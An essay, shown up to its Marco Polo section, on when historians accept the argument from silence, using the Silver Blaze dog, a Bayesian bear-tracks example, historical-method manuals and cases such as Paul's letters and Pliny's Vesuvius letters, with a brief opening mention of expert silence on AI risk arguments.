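# The argument from silence: when historians accept it, and whether it applies to AI researchers who have not answered AI risk arguments

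## What an argument from silence claims

In an argument from silence (*argumentum e silentio*), someone concludes from a source's failure to mention something that it did not happen, did not exist, or was unknown to the author. Historians use this argument often but strongly distrust it. Duncan (2012) reports in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* that it is difficult to find anyone in any field who uses the phrase approvingly.

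AI risk arguments hold that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humans. Some people count the lack of expert replies as support for these arguments, while others take it as a sign that experts find them worthless. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had first guessed that the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern and were not bothering to engage, but later gave up this view.

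The standard form of the argument has four lines. *Argumentum e silentio* (1984), a chapter on surprising silences in ancient Jewish and Christian sources, sets them out much like this, with X for the author and Y for the supposed fact:

1. X does not mention Y.
2. X would have known of Y, if Y were true.
3. X would have mentioned Y.
4. So Y is not true.

A careful reading of X is usually enough to check that it does not mention Y. Lines 2 and 3 are harder to check because they concern what would have happened if Y had been true, which nobody can look up. Line 2 is the knowledge condition, which holds if the silent author would have known about Y had it been true. Line 3 is the expected-mention condition, which holds if an author who knew about Y would have been expected to record it in X. Nearly every dispute over an argument from silence is about one of these two conditions.

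### The dog in "Silver Blaze"

The best-known example is fictional. In Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes story *Silver Blaze* (1892), a racehorse vanishes overnight from a stable on Dartmoor, and searchers find its trainer, John Straker, dead on the moor. The police arrest Fitzroy Simpson, a London bookmaker who had come to the stable the evening before looking for racing tips. Holmes draws the inspector's attention to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". The inspector objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes answers that this was the curious incident. He later explains that someone had led a horse out of the stable, yet the dog had not barked enough to wake the two lads asleep in the loft, so the visitor must have been someone the dog knew well. The visitor was Straker, who meant to lame the horse and died when it kicked him.

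The inference fits the four lines if barking counts as a kind of mention:

1. The dog did not bark.
2. The dog would have noticed a stranger in the stable.
3. The dog would have barked at a stranger it noticed.
4. So no stranger came.

The horse was gone, so somebody had certainly come, and "no stranger" therefore pointed to someone the dog knew.

Now suppose Straker had kept a cat in the stable instead. The cat would have been silent too, so line 1 would be just as true of it, but nobody would conclude anything about the thief, because cats do not raise the alarm at strangers. We can infer something about the thief from the dog's silence only because we believe that dogs bark at strangers.

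Holmes has weaker grounds for his beliefs about the dog than he lets on. Duncan points out that it could have been asleep or drugged, and so would not have noticed a stranger. Drugging is plausible, since someone put opium in the stable boy's supper that night. Or the dog could have noticed a stranger but stayed quiet because the thief fed it. Holmes checks none of these possibilities, and neither Watson nor the inspector asks him to.

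Line 1 is also open to doubt, because Holmes was not there and infers that the dog was quiet from the lack of any report of a bark. Duncan calls this a double-layered argument from silence. The witnesses were the lads in the loft, whom Holmes himself describes earlier in the story as sound sleepers. The third lad, on guard below, was unconscious from the opium. The dog could have barked for some time without any of them noticing.

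The story also doesn't support the premise that this dog barks at strangers, which rests only on what everybody knows about dogs. Holmes learned there was a dog in the stable from the Simpson incident, when the boy on guard ran to let it loose. That is the one occasion in the story when a stranger is known to have come close to the dog, and Doyle reports no barking then either. This may mean nothing, since Holmes is summarising the evening for Watson and had no need to mention every noise.

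Holmes can argue from the dog's silence because he uses it only to identify a suspect. He then looks for ordinary evidence: a surgical knife in the dead man's hand, a dressmaker's bill made out to another name, and three sheep that had recently gone lame, on which Straker had been practising. Duncan describes the dog's silence as a stepping-stone to firmer ground. It is much easier for an argument from silence to provide a lead like this than to establish a conclusion alone.

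### What one can conclude

Four statements cannot all be true: the author does not mention Y, the author would have known of Y if it were true, an author who knew of Y would have mentioned it, and Y is true. If the first is true, at least one of the others must be false. The silence alone does not show which, so the same gap in a text can support different conclusions.

The usual choice is to give up Y. If Y is an event, the conclusion is that it did not happen, as with the stranger in the stable. If Y is a document, the conclusion is that nobody wrote it, because people who ought to have cited it do not. The argument is riskier for documents, because a text can sit in a few libraries for years, while a battle or a fire has witnesses. In 1103 the Chinese monk Changlu Zongze wrote a code of rules for Chan Buddhist monasteries. A contemporary's preface to a collection of his writings does not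 mention the code, and neither do his biographers. A historian with only those sources could reasonably have concluded that the code never existed. But a copy survives, and in it Zongze identifies himself as the author.

Another choice is to give up the knowledge condition and conclude that the author did not know. Duncan's main historical case is an example. Paul of Tarsus wrote his letters in the 50s and early 60s CE, before the gospels were written. He writes about Jesus at length and mentions the crucifixion, a few teachings and several appearances after the resurrection, but he does not mention the parables, the virgin birth, John the Baptist, the trial or Judas. Some scholars infer that Paul knew little about Jesus's life. The events could still have happened just as the gospels tell them, without Paul having heard of them.

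Scholars who reject the inference dispute the expected-mention condition. Perhaps Paul's readers already knew the stories, or Paul trusted his own revelation more than other people's reports, or the stories did not suit what he wanted to teach. Duncan thinks these explanations must also account for what Paul did include. If the congregation in Corinth already knew the basics, why did Paul list the appearances for them in such detail? And when Paul recounts his quarrel with Peter at Antioch, he does not mention Peter's failure on the night of Jesus's arrest, though it would have been useful there. Specialists remain divided on the question.

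Someone who is sure of Y, and sure that the author knew of it and ought to have mentioned it, may instead conclude that the author concealed it on purpose. *Argumentum e silentio* calls this the reverse argument. The chapter treats both the direct and the reverse argument as sound in principle, but says that in practice each depends on whether its individual steps hold.

### How it differs from an argument from ignorance

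People often confuse the argument from silence with the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of proof for one side as proof of the other. For example, someone might argue that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has shown that there is. The same reasoning equally supports the opposite conclusion, because nobody has shown that there is none, and this suggests that the reasoning is flawed. The argument from ignorance includes no account of who should have supplied the missing evidence or why we should have expected them to.

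An argument from silence must identify a particular author or witness and claim that this person would have known about an event and would have recorded it. A critic can investigate both claims. If a chronicle doesn't mention a fire, for example, the critic can check whether the chronicler was in the city that year and whether the chronicler recorded other fires. The answers may defeat the argument.

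The line between the two is not sharp, and an argument from ignorance can become stronger after a proper search. Duncan repeats a textbook example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which the FBI investigates a "Mr. X" at length, finds nothing to show that he is a communist, and concludes that he probably is not one. The conclusion still rests on a lack of evidence, but the FBI has searched, and there is some reason to think it would have found evidence if he were a communist. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) explains that Walton's test is whether one can truthfully say "if this were true, I would have evidence of it", and that there is no argument if the evidence would be missing even if the claim were true.

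### When silence is evidence

Most real cases fall between those two extremes. A chronicler would probably have heard about a fire, and would probably have written it down. Stephens therefore treats the matter as one of probability. One of the paper's examples is whether a bear came to a cabin in the night, given that there are no tracks in the snow outside it this morning.

Suppose that bears visit on 20 nights out of every 100. The prior probability of a visit, meaning its probability before anyone looks at the snow, is then 20 per cent. Suppose also that a visiting bear leaves visible tracks 18 times out of 20, and that nothing else leaves tracks like them. Then 82 of every 100 mornings have no visible tracks: 80 when no bear came, and 2 when a bear came but left none. So finding no tracks lowers the probability that a bear came from 20 per cent to 2 in 82, or a little over 2 per cent.

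The size of this drop depends on the likelihood ratio of the silence, which is the probability of the silence if the fact is not real divided by its probability if the fact is real. A morning without tracks is certain if there is no bear and has a 10 per cent chance if there is one, so the ratio is 10. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the silence counts against the fact.

If it snows before dawn on some nights, so that half of all bear visits leave no visible tracks by morning, the ratio falls to 2. Out of 100 mornings, 90 now have no tracks, and a bear came before 10 of those 90. The chance that a bear came, given no tracks, is therefore 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. The missing tracks are still evidence against a visit, but much weaker than before.

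Stephens adds the case of a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. If the friend never misses any, there are no tracks in the morning whether or not a bear came, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the chance of a visit stays at 20 per cent. The same is true for someone who stays in bed and never looks outside, because they would see no tracks either way.

So silence is evidence against an event only if the silence is less likely when the event happened than when it didn't. For a written source, this depends on the knowledge condition (the author would have known of the event) and the expected-mention condition (an author who knew of it would have mentioned it). If the author might well have missed the event, or might have known of it and not cared, silence becomes more likely even if the event took place. Each doubt therefore brings the ratio of the two probabilities closer to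 1, which makes the silence weaker evidence.

For this reason, the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is, taken literally, false in most cases where somebody has looked. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about the lack of evidence for intelligent life elsewhere. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why the slogan is wrong in a passage that Econlib quotes. The probability you start with is a weighted average of the probability you would reach after seeing the evidence and the one you would reach after not seeing it. If seeing tracks would raise the probability of a bear above the initial 20 per cent, not seeing them must lower it.

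How far silence lowers the probability of a claim depends on how likely we would be to find evidence if the claim were true, and on how probable the claim was beforehand. Yudkowsky gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never lived. To see the effect of the prior probability, suppose bears visited on 90 nights out of 100 and snow hid the tracks after half of those visits. A morning without tracks would then lower the chance of a visit only to about 82 per cent. The missing tracks would be evidence against a visit, but a visit would still be likely.

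People who like the slogan are right about two things. Absence of evidence does not *prove* absence, and if that is all they mean, Stephens agrees with them. It is also no evidence where nobody has looked. For example, if no one has tested a drug for side effects, the lack of reported side effects gives no reason to think it safe. But neither point helps with the inspectors in Iraq, who did look. That case depends on how likely they were to find weapons if there were any, which the slogan doesn't help us judge.

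Duncan objects that this mathematical approach needs numbers as inputs, and for Paul's letters there are none. Nobody has counted how often first-century letter writers repeated stories their readers already knew. In practice an expert estimates the probability, and Duncan concludes that much of the argument's force depends on whether the audience trusts that expert. The objection is fair, but it applies just as much to a historian who writes that Paul "would surely have mentioned" something without using the word probability, because that historian is also making an estimate, one close to 100 per cent.

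## The conditions historians set

In nearly all manuals of historical method, a historian who argues from silence must ask whether the author would have known of a fact the source doesn't mention, and whether the author would have recorded it. The manuals differ on how sure the historian has to be of the answers, whether the silent source must be a complete list, and what to do about documents that no longer exist.

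### Langlois and Seignobos

The best-known rules come from *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), a handbook by the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos. They discuss the argument from silence in a chapter on "constructive reasoning", their name for filling the gaps between documents by inference. They think such reasoning has brought more serious errors into history than any other method. One of their precautions is to write out every argument in logical form, because in bad reasoning the major premise (the general rule the argument relies on) is "generally monstrous".

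In everyday life, they note, people argue from silence by saying that if something were true, we would have heard of it. This assumes that if an event had happened, some surviving document would mention it. For that always to be true, someone would have to have observed and recorded every fact, and every record would have to have survived. But most events were never written down, and most of what people wrote has been lost. The assumption is therefore false in general, and a historian can argue from silence only where something about the particular case makes it true.

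Langlois and Seignobos set two restrictions. One is the survival condition, which requires that a record of the fact, if anyone had made one, would have reached us and somebody would have noticed it. If a lost document may have mentioned the fact, "we can conclude nothing" from the lack of a surviving one. This makes the argument much less useful for ancient history than for the nineteenth century. Some historians try to escape the condition by assuming that the lost documents contained nothing interesting, since otherwise people would have kept them. Langlois and Seignobos answer that manuscripts survive by pure chance. That is too strong, since medieval copyists chose what to copy, but the answer still works because a monk's reasons for copying a text had little to do with what a modern historian hopes to find in it.

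Langlois and Seignobos also require that the fact be one that people could not have failed to observe and record. They point out that anyone who collects reports of a particular kind of event, such as earthquakes, rabies or stranded whales, soon learns that it is far more common than people think. Authorities also keep things out of the record. A historian who finds no complaints from peasants may conclude that the peasants had nothing to complain about, and they blame this mistake for the widespread belief in the "good old times".

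Taken literally, these restrictions would rule out almost every argument from silence about the ancient world. But Langlois and Seignobos then add that the conclusive silence is that of a document in which the fact "would naturally be mentioned", rather than the absence of any document. If a historian argues that nobody mentions a battle, any lost manuscript might have mentioned it. If the historian argues that one surviving chronicle ought to have mentioned it, lost manuscripts matter much less, because the argument rests on a document we still have. The remaining risk is that the chronicle itself is damaged, for example by a missing page.

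They accept the argument in two kinds of case. The first involves an exhaustive source, one whose author set out to record every fact of a given class and must have known them all. Their examples are Tacitus's description of the peoples of Germany, written in 98 CE, and the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices that covers all the provinces of the empire. They write that if a people or province is missing from these lists, that proves it did not exist at the time.

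The register is a much better example than Tacitus because an official listing the empire's own provinces could hardly have been unaware of one. Tacitus wrote about peoples who mostly lived beyond the frontier, and at the end of the work he declines to vouch for the stories about the most distant of them. He may well have meant to include every people, which would satisfy the expected-mention condition, but he could easily have been unaware of a small one in the interior.

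In the other kind of case, the fact would have made such an impression on the author that they were bound to mention it. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, wrote a long history of the Frankish kings. Langlois and Seignobos argue that if the Frankish people had held regular assemblies, Gregory could not have described the kings' lives without mentioning those assemblies. This inference rests entirely on a judgement about what would have struck Gregory, since he was not listing Frankish institutions. It is weaker because the assemblies would have been regular, and writers often leave out things that happen every year.

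Charles Briggs, an American Old Testament scholar, argues in *The Argument E Silentio* (1883) that what a document would naturally mention depends on the author's scope, meaning the subject and purpose of the work. The Book of Esther, for example, names the Persian king 187 times but never names God. Briggs explains that its author wanted to tell how the feast of Purim began and to encourage loyalty to the Jewish nation, so the purpose was political rather than religious. The explanation is plausible, but the method is risky because once we know what an author left out, we can easily describe the author's purpose in a way that makes the omission look natural.

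Briggs has a better check for the Book of Job, which is to compare it with the Book of Proverbs. Job does not mention the law of Moses, the temple or the priesthood, and some scholars had inferred that its author lived before the law existed. Briggs points out that Proverbs omits the same sort of thing, yet nobody dates Proverbs that early. Books of this type evidently omit such matters regardless of when their authors lived, so the omission does not help to date Job.

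One of his other examples comes close to the French ideal of an exhaustive source. According to an old tradition, the Bible translator William Tyndale studied at the University of Marburg in the 1520s. The university's register of students does not include Tyndale's name, though it does include that of Patrick Hamilton, a Scottish reformer, which shows that it covered visitors from Britain. But the register shows only that nobody enrolled under the name Tyndale, and a man hiding from the English authorities had reason to use another.

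In 1925 the historian Zhang Yinlin used the rules of Langlois and Seignobos against another historian, Gu Jiegang, who had argued that later writers built up the traditional account of China's first rulers in layers. Part of Gu's evidence was that the oldest texts do not mention the rulers who supposedly came first. By the French rules this silence is weak evidence, because the oldest surviving texts are largely poems, speeches and sayings, whose authors did not intend to list past rulers.

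Chinese scholars still disagree about this. *"Doubting Antiquity" and "Moving Beyond Doubting Antiquity"* (2010), a collection from the journal *Wen Shi Zhe*, includes an article by Peng Guoliang whose title calls Zhang's thesis a false proposition that has been popular for over eighty years. Many early manuscripts on bamboo strips have been found since Gu wrote. Another contributor, Yang Chunmei, quotes the palaeographer Qiu Xigui, who used them to show that Gu had dated some books and legends too late, so the worry about lost documents was justified. But Qiu also thinks Gu was roughly right that the single line of early rulers took shape only from the Warring States period (which began in the fifth century BCE). One of the new manuscripts covers the time before the legendary ruler Yao and does not contain the traditional sequence of five emperors. This silence is stronger evidence than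 Gu had, because the text deals with the period in question, although that part of the manuscript is badly damaged.

### Garraghan, Lange, and Howell and Prevenier

Gilbert Garraghan, an American Jesuit historian, gives a shorter rule in *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), which Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) quotes. His two conditions are that the writer would certainly have known about the fact if it were real and, knowing it, would certainly have mentioned it in the circumstances. When both hold, he says, the argument proves its point with "moral certainty", an old term for being sure enough to act, though without mathematical proof.

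These are the knowledge condition and the expected-mention condition with the word "certainly" added to each. Garraghan thinks a writer would certainly have known a fact only if it was important and easy to find out. The writer would certainly have mentioned it only if silence was against the writer's interests, for example by damaging a reputation, a family or a church, or by helping an enemy. If a general's enemies accuse him of cowardice, and he answers them in a memoir that does not mention any medal for bravery, he probably never won one.

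Self-interest is a good reason to expect someone to speak, but it is a strange requirement. The officials who compiled the *Notitia dignitatum* had no obvious personal stake in including each province, so historians who took this part of Garraghan's rule literally would have to give up the best example Langlois and Seignobos offer.

Garraghan's cautions are more useful, because they show how easily historians can misjudge what someone would "certainly" have known. One is that news travelled badly before modern times, even among people in high positions. In about 405 Augustine, the leading theologian of the Latin church, did not know that orthodox bishops had held a council at Sardica some sixty years before. Yet he knew about the rival council that their Arian opponents held nearby at the same time, and he knew of works by Athanasius and Hilary that often refer to the council at Sardica.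 When he became a bishop, neither he nor the elderly bishop he was joining knew that the Council of Nicaea had forbidden two bishops to hold office in the same city. Most historians would have said that he certainly knew about both the council at Sardica and the Nicene rule.

The other caution is that ancient and medieval writers had their own ideas of what was worth recording. Scriptural Mormonism quotes Garraghan's example of the first-century historian Josephus, who does not mention Herod's massacre of the infants at Bethlehem. Garraghan suggests that Josephus either had not heard of it or thought it minor among Herod's crimes.

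John Lange went through a number of older handbooks for an article called *The Argument from Silence* (1966). As Duncan reports, he took from them three conditions for arguing that an event did not happen:

1. There is a surviving document that does not mention the event.
2. The author meant to list every event of that class.
3. The event was one that the author could not have overlooked if it had happened.

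The surviving document is the silence itself. "Could not have overlooked" is a strict form of the knowledge condition. The intention to list everything is a special way of meeting the expected-mention condition. A historian who uses Gregory of Tours has to guess what Gregory found interesting. A complete list removes that guesswork because its author meant to include dull items too.

Even these conditions do not quite guarantee the conclusion. Someone who knows every province and means to list them all can still skip one by accident. A copyist can also drop a line, which is a real possibility for the *Notitia dignitatum* because historians read it in copies of a lost medieval manuscript.

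Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, in *From Reliable Sources* (2001), also require that the author claimed to give a complete account. But they ask only that the author was in a position to have the information, a much weaker condition than being unable to overlook it. They therefore treat the silence only as presumptive evidence, which stands until somebody produces something better. They warn that historians cannot assume an observer would automatically have written a fact down, since authors record only what seems important to them.

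| Manual | Demands certainty? | Demands an exhaustive source? | Mentions survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langlois and Seignobos (1898) | Yes: the fact could not have gone unrecorded | In one of the two cases they accept | Yes: lost documents defeat the argument |
| Garraghan (1946) | Yes, for both knowledge and mention | No | Not among his two conditions |
| Lange (1966) | Yes, for knowledge | Yes | Only that the silent document survives |
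| Howell and Prevenier (2001) | No | Yes | Not among their conditions |

The requirement that the source be exhaustive makes the largest practical difference. Paul's letters don't meet it, since nobody thinks Paul was trying to list the events of Jesus's life. A historian who follows Lange's conditions would therefore draw no conclusion from what Paul leaves out, however odd the omission looks. Garraghan's rule would permit the argument if someone could show that Paul would certainly have used the missing stories. The argument about the assemblies of the Franks also fails Lange's conditions, although Langlois and Seignobos thought it conclusive.

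Requiring complete lists prevents mistakes. For example, some biographers of the monk Zongze don't mention the monastic code he wrote. Under this rule, a historian could not have denied, on the basis of their silence, that he wrote it, unless one of them had been trying to list all his works. But there are few complete lists from most periods, and they tend to cover things like provinces, taxpayers and students rather than most of what historians want to know.

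### "Certainly" and "probably"

The word "certainly" also changes the logic of the argument. Walter Richard Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, provides a good example. Papias was a bishop in the early second century whose writings are lost, and we know about them largely from the fourth-century church historian Eusebius. Eusebius does not report that Papias knew the gospels of Luke or John. Cassels wrote that if Papias had shown any recognition of John's gospel, Eusebius "would certainly have mentioned the fact". Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out his reasoning in steps, which begin roughly like this:

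1. If Papias had known these gospels, Eusebius would have mentioned it.
2. Eusebius does not mention it.
3. So Papias did not know these gospels.

This argument is deductively valid, meaning that if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be true. Logicians call the pattern *modus tollens* (if A then B; not B; therefore not A). Garraghan's rule has the same form.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise, nearly always line 1. Line 1 assumes that Papias was certain to refer to the gospels if he knew them, and that Eusebius was certain to notice the reference and report it. If any of these was merely likely, line 1 is false as stated. Historians seldom know such things for certain about anyone, as Garraghan's own stories about Augustine show. Words like "surely" and "certainly" can obscure this uncertainty. Milstead quotes the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, who argues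 that if the writer of Mark's gospel had believed in the virgin birth, he would surely have mentioned it. Ehrman may be right, but his argument needs evidence that the writer would surely have done so.

The obvious repair is to replace "certainly" with "probably":

1. If Y were true, X would probably have mentioned it.
2. X does not mention it.
3. So Y is probably not true.

This is invalid, although it looks just as good. If bears visit the cabin in the snow on 990 of every 1,000 nights, and 90 per cent of visits leave visible tracks, then a bear that came probably left tracks. But 109 of the 1,000 mornings have no tracks, and a bear came before 99 of those, so the chance that a bear came before a morning without tracks is still about 91 per cent. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, because the argument leaves out the prior probability of a visit.

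A historian who is less than certain therefore needs an argument that works with degrees of probability from the start. According to Milstead, Lange first tried to turn the historians' conditions into a valid deductive argument, then concluded that somebody would have to develop a probabilistic version. Duncan adds that Lange hoped a historian and a "probability logician" would work out the guidelines together.

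Lange was not very hopeful about finding the numbers. Historians can estimate how often chroniclers record fires by counting fires and chronicles, but an event may be the only one of its type, which leaves nothing to count. Lange thought it might be impossible even to say whether a given historian was more likely than not to have heard of the event. Until somebody solved this, he wrote, historians would have to keep relying on "their hunches". The philosopher Timothy McGrew later made the job more manageable by splitting one large guess into several smaller ones.

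### Whether historians should use the argument at all

Some historians reject the argument from silence. Errietta Bissa, in a book on governments and foreign trade in early Greece, writes that "arguments from silence are not valid". David Hackett Fischer went further in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), arguing that evidence must always be affirmative and that negative evidence "is no evidence at all" (quoted in *Negative Evidence?* (2014), a short Evidence Explained article for genealogists).

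If "valid" has its logical meaning, Bissa's statement is too broad, because the version of the argument with "certainly" is valid. Her statement is much easier to defend as a working rule for her own subject, because very little written evidence about early Greek trade survives and a historian can rarely be confident that a missing document never existed.

Fischer objects to the whole idea of negative evidence, but a reader's comment on the same article answers him well. The reader's ancestors came from the Achterhoek, a region in the east of the Netherlands where the burial records are poor. Parents there usually named their first son after his father's father, but only if the grandfather was already dead. If a man called Hendrik had a grandson named Jan and then another named Hendrik, he probably died between the two births. The reader has sometimes narrowed a death down to a few weeks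 in this way. There is no direct record that the grandfather was alive when Jan was born. The evidence is that Jan did not get his name, which local custom would probably have given him if the grandfather had been dead.

In *Arguments From Silence* (2017), the sinologist E. Bruce Brooks defends the argument on more general grounds. He writes that if something did not exist at a certain time and place, silence is the only evidence its absence could have left in the record. A historian who refused to argue from silence could therefore never conclude that anything was absent. This is a slight exaggeration, since a writer may state outright that a town had no walls. But people rarely record what is not there, especially when nobody has thought of it yet, so most claims about when a custom or an idea began depend on silence in the earlier sources.

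Brooks lists twelve innocent explanations for such silences. The text may be too short, for instance, or the thing may be too familiar to need mentioning. China had tigers, but elite Chinese graves contain no tiger bones because tigers had no part in the burial ritual. Some explanations concern what the writer knew, or whether modern readers have understood the text, but nine of the twelve are reasons why someone who knew of the thing would still have left it out. This suggests that the expected-mention condition is usually the harder one to meet. Brooks considers the case stronger when an idea is missing before a certain date and present after it, or when something else takes the place of the missing thing. Both are true of Hendrik's grandsons, since the name is missing at one birth and present at the next, and the first boy got a different name.

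In *Historical Evidence and Argument* (2005), David Henige considers arguments from silence risky but sometimes illuminating. In a passage that Evidence Explained contrasts with Fischer's, he tells historians to respect "contextually suggestive silence", investigate it, and use it where it is relevant. Lange similarly thought that a strict ban would rule out many historical arguments that everyone regards as reasonable, and that historians should judge each case separately.

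Duncan stresses the audience's trust in the expert who makes the judgment, and gives the example of Sherlock Holmes. The police might have ignored a passer-by who remarked that the dog was quiet, but they took the remark seriously because Holmes made it. Duncan therefore rewrites the argument about Paul so that the conclusion includes the words "in my professional opinion as an expert", and regards this clause as part of the argument.

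This seems right as a description of how audiences behave. Most people don't know what a first-century letter writer would have mentioned, so they have to trust someone who does. But the expert is judging the habits of a particular author, and other people can often check those habits. Anyone who doubted Holmes could have sent a stranger to the stable and listened for the dog's bark. Paul's habits are harder to check because only a few of his letters survive, and those are the letters in dispute. That may be why specialists have not settled the question.

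Cassels wrote with an expert's confidence that Eusebius never failed to list the New Testament books that earlier writers used. The biblical scholar J. B. Lightfoot tested this claim against early Christian works that Eusebius described and that still exist. Clement of Rome refers by name to Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and Theophilus of Antioch quotes the opening of John's gospel and names John as the author. Eusebius mentions neither reference. Irenaeus cites twelve of Paul's letters, and Eusebius leaves out all of them in the chapter that describes Irenaeus's use of scripture. If these works had also been lost, Cassels's method would have led him to conclude, wrongly, that their writers had not used these books.

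Lightfoot also found the reason for the silence, which is that Eusebius had said he would note every use of a *disputed* book but pass on only interesting stories about books everyone accepted. Briggs, who reports this part of the argument, agrees with Lightfoot that the silence counts in favour of John's gospel, because if earlier writers had disputed it, Eusebius would have collected their references to it. Although this does not show that Papias had read the gospel, it does show that, as far as Eusebius knew, nobody in the church had questioned it. Cassels wanted to prove nearly the opposite from the same silence.

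## Checking a silence against the conditions

A historian can turn the conditions in the manuals into questions about a particular case, starting with the source itself.

### Is the source silent, and is it the right source?

The dates of Changlu Zongze's biographies make their silence about his monastic code of 1103 look less odd. Foulk's *Chanyuan qinggui and Other “Rules of Purity” in Chinese Buddhism* dates the oldest surviving biography to 1101, two years before the code, so it could not have mentioned the code. The later biographies add little solid information to the first, which suggests that they mostly repeat it.

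The biographers were also not trying to list everything Zongze wrote. The 1101 biography belongs to a collection whose compiler wanted to show that each monk was part of the Chan lineage, an unbroken line of masters and pupils. For each monk, he sketched a career and gave a few quotations. About a century later Zongxiao, who promoted the rival Pure Land tradition, claimed Zongze as one of its great teachers because of his essays on its teachings.

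A historian looking for evidence of a monastic code would naturally check other monastic codes, and Zongze's is easy to find there. Printers reissued it in 1111 and 1202, with a note in the second edition that heavy use had worn out the old woodblocks. Japanese monks who visited China took it home as a standard. The compiler of an imperial code in the 1330s names it among his sources. Even if every copy had disappeared, a historian who looked in these places would have known that it existed.

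The code's translator, Yifa, used Zongze's case in a dispute about an older set of rules. Chan tradition holds that the master Baizhang (749–814) wrote the first rules for Chan monasteries. Foulk and the Japanese scholar Kondo Ryoichi doubt this because no early source mentions such a text. Wu (2003) explains in *The Origins of Buddhist Monastic Codes in China* that Yifa replies that sources about Zongze don't mention his code either, though he certainly wrote one.

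That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the silence of biographers, but Foulk has a better argument, which relies on Zongze. Zongze collected every set of Chan rules he could find, consulted senior monks, and badly wanted Baizhang's authority for his own code. Foulk concludes that Zongze even wrote thirty rules himself and presented them as Baizhang's. Foulk calls it "unthinkable" that Zongze would have found a rule book by Baizhang and failed to mention or include it. Zongze's code is a much better source for this question than any biography, but it shows only that he could not find such a book nearly three hundred years after Baizhang's death, when every copy might already have been lost.

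### Would the author have known?

There were Christians in Rome from the reign of Claudius (41–54 CE). The poets Martial and Juvenal wrote there around the end of the first century and made fun of nearly everyone in the city, but they never clearly mention Christians. Both poets mock Jews, and a new sect that worshipped an executed criminal looks like ideal material for them too. A historian who had only their poems might conclude that no Christians had reached Rome yet.

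That conclusion would be false, most likely because the knowledge condition fails. The classicist Timothy Barnes writes that in 100 CE most inhabitants of the empire were unaware of the Christians among them or uninterested in them. Even well-placed Romans could know very little. Pliny the Younger, a senator and lawyer who had spent much of his career in Rome, told the emperor Trajan in about 112 that he had never attended a trial of Christians and was unsure how to conduct one. The poets may also have mistaken Christians they met for Jews.

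Some educated Romans did know about the Christians. The historian Tacitus, writing a few years after Pliny's letter, describes how Nero blamed them for the great fire of 64 and had some of them burned as torches. Juvenal has a line about people burning upright as a punishment for offending Nero's favourite, Tigellinus. He may have had the same executions in mind, but he doesn't say who the victims were. He may have heard of the burnings without knowing anything about the religion, or known about it and not cared. The poems don't show which, and either would explain the silence.

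Because modern readers know that Christianity later became the religion of the empire, they easily overestimate how much Martial and Juvenal would have known about it. When the two poets were writing, Christians were a small group that a busy poet could miss.

### Would the author have thought it worth recording?

Hindsight also distorts our view of what an author would have found important. King John of England granted Magna Carta to rebellious barons in June 1215, and later historians have praised it as a great national document. Krishnaji Chitnis, in a handbook on historical research, says that writers of the time recorded nothing about its greatness because they saw it as one of several similar feudal documents. Chroniclers did report that John had made the agreement, so they were silent only about its importance.

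They were also right, because in 1215 the charter was a failed peace treaty. The pope annulled it about ten weeks after John granted it, and civil war followed. It gained its standing later, through reissues under John's son, and people first called it the "great" charter to distinguish it from a shorter one about the royal forests. A historian can't expect chroniclers in 1215 to have celebrated Magna Carta, because they didn't know how important it would become.

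An author may also leave out something that everyone at the time considered enormous, because it doesn't belong in that kind of text. Pliny the Younger was staying on the Bay of Naples when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. He later described the eruption in detail in two letters, but neither names Pompeii or Herculaneum, the towns it buried. The philosophers Sven Bernecker and Duncan Pritchard give this as an example of how reasoning from silence can mislead us.

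Pliny certainly knew what had happened to Pompeii and Herculaneum, but Tacitus had asked him for an account of how his uncle died. The first letter describes how his uncle, who commanded the fleet at Misenum, sailed towards the eruption to rescue people and died on the shore at Stabiae. The second describes what Pliny and his mother went through at Misenum. None of these events took place in Pompeii or Herculaneum.

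The letters also mention the destroyed cities without naming them. Pliny writes that his uncle died in a disaster that destroyed whole cities and their people, and Tacitus would have known which cities he meant. A historian who searched the letters for the word "Pompeii" would find nothing and miss this reference.

### Marco Polo

The Venetian traveller Marco Polo claimed to have spent seventeen years in China under its Mongol ruler, Kublai Khan. He dictated his account to a romance writer, Rusticello, in a Genoese prison in 1298. In 1995 Frances Wood, curator of the Chinese collections at the British Library, argued in *Did Marco Polo Go to China?* that he had probably travelled no further than his family's trading posts on the Black Sea and in Constantinople. Neville-Hadley recalls in *Marco Polo’s book on China omits tea, chopsticks, bound feet* that Wood's book caused a public furore.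 Specialists were less surprised; according to de Rachewiltz in *F. Wood's did Marco Polo go to China?*, writers had made most of the arguments since the beginning of the nineteenth century.

Nobody doubts that thirteenth-century China had tea, so Wood explains Polo's silence about it by rejecting the knowledge condition. Wood argues that anyone who had lived in China would have known about tea and mentioned it, and that Polo therefore had not lived there.

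Laxman Satya sets out this case sympathetically in *Debunking the Myth* (Education About Asia, 1999). The cities Polo claimed to have visited were full of teahouses. Wood says the Chinese did not entertain at home, so an official with his connections would have been a guest in them. Foot-binding was popular among the upper classes, with whom he claimed to mix. The overland route he said he took would have led him past the Great Wall. Yet he does not mention teahouses, foot-binding, the Wall, chopsticks or printing, and no Chinese source mentions him. Wood also has evidence that does not depend on silence. Polo claims that his family helped the Mongols win the siege of Xiangyang, which ended before he reached China.

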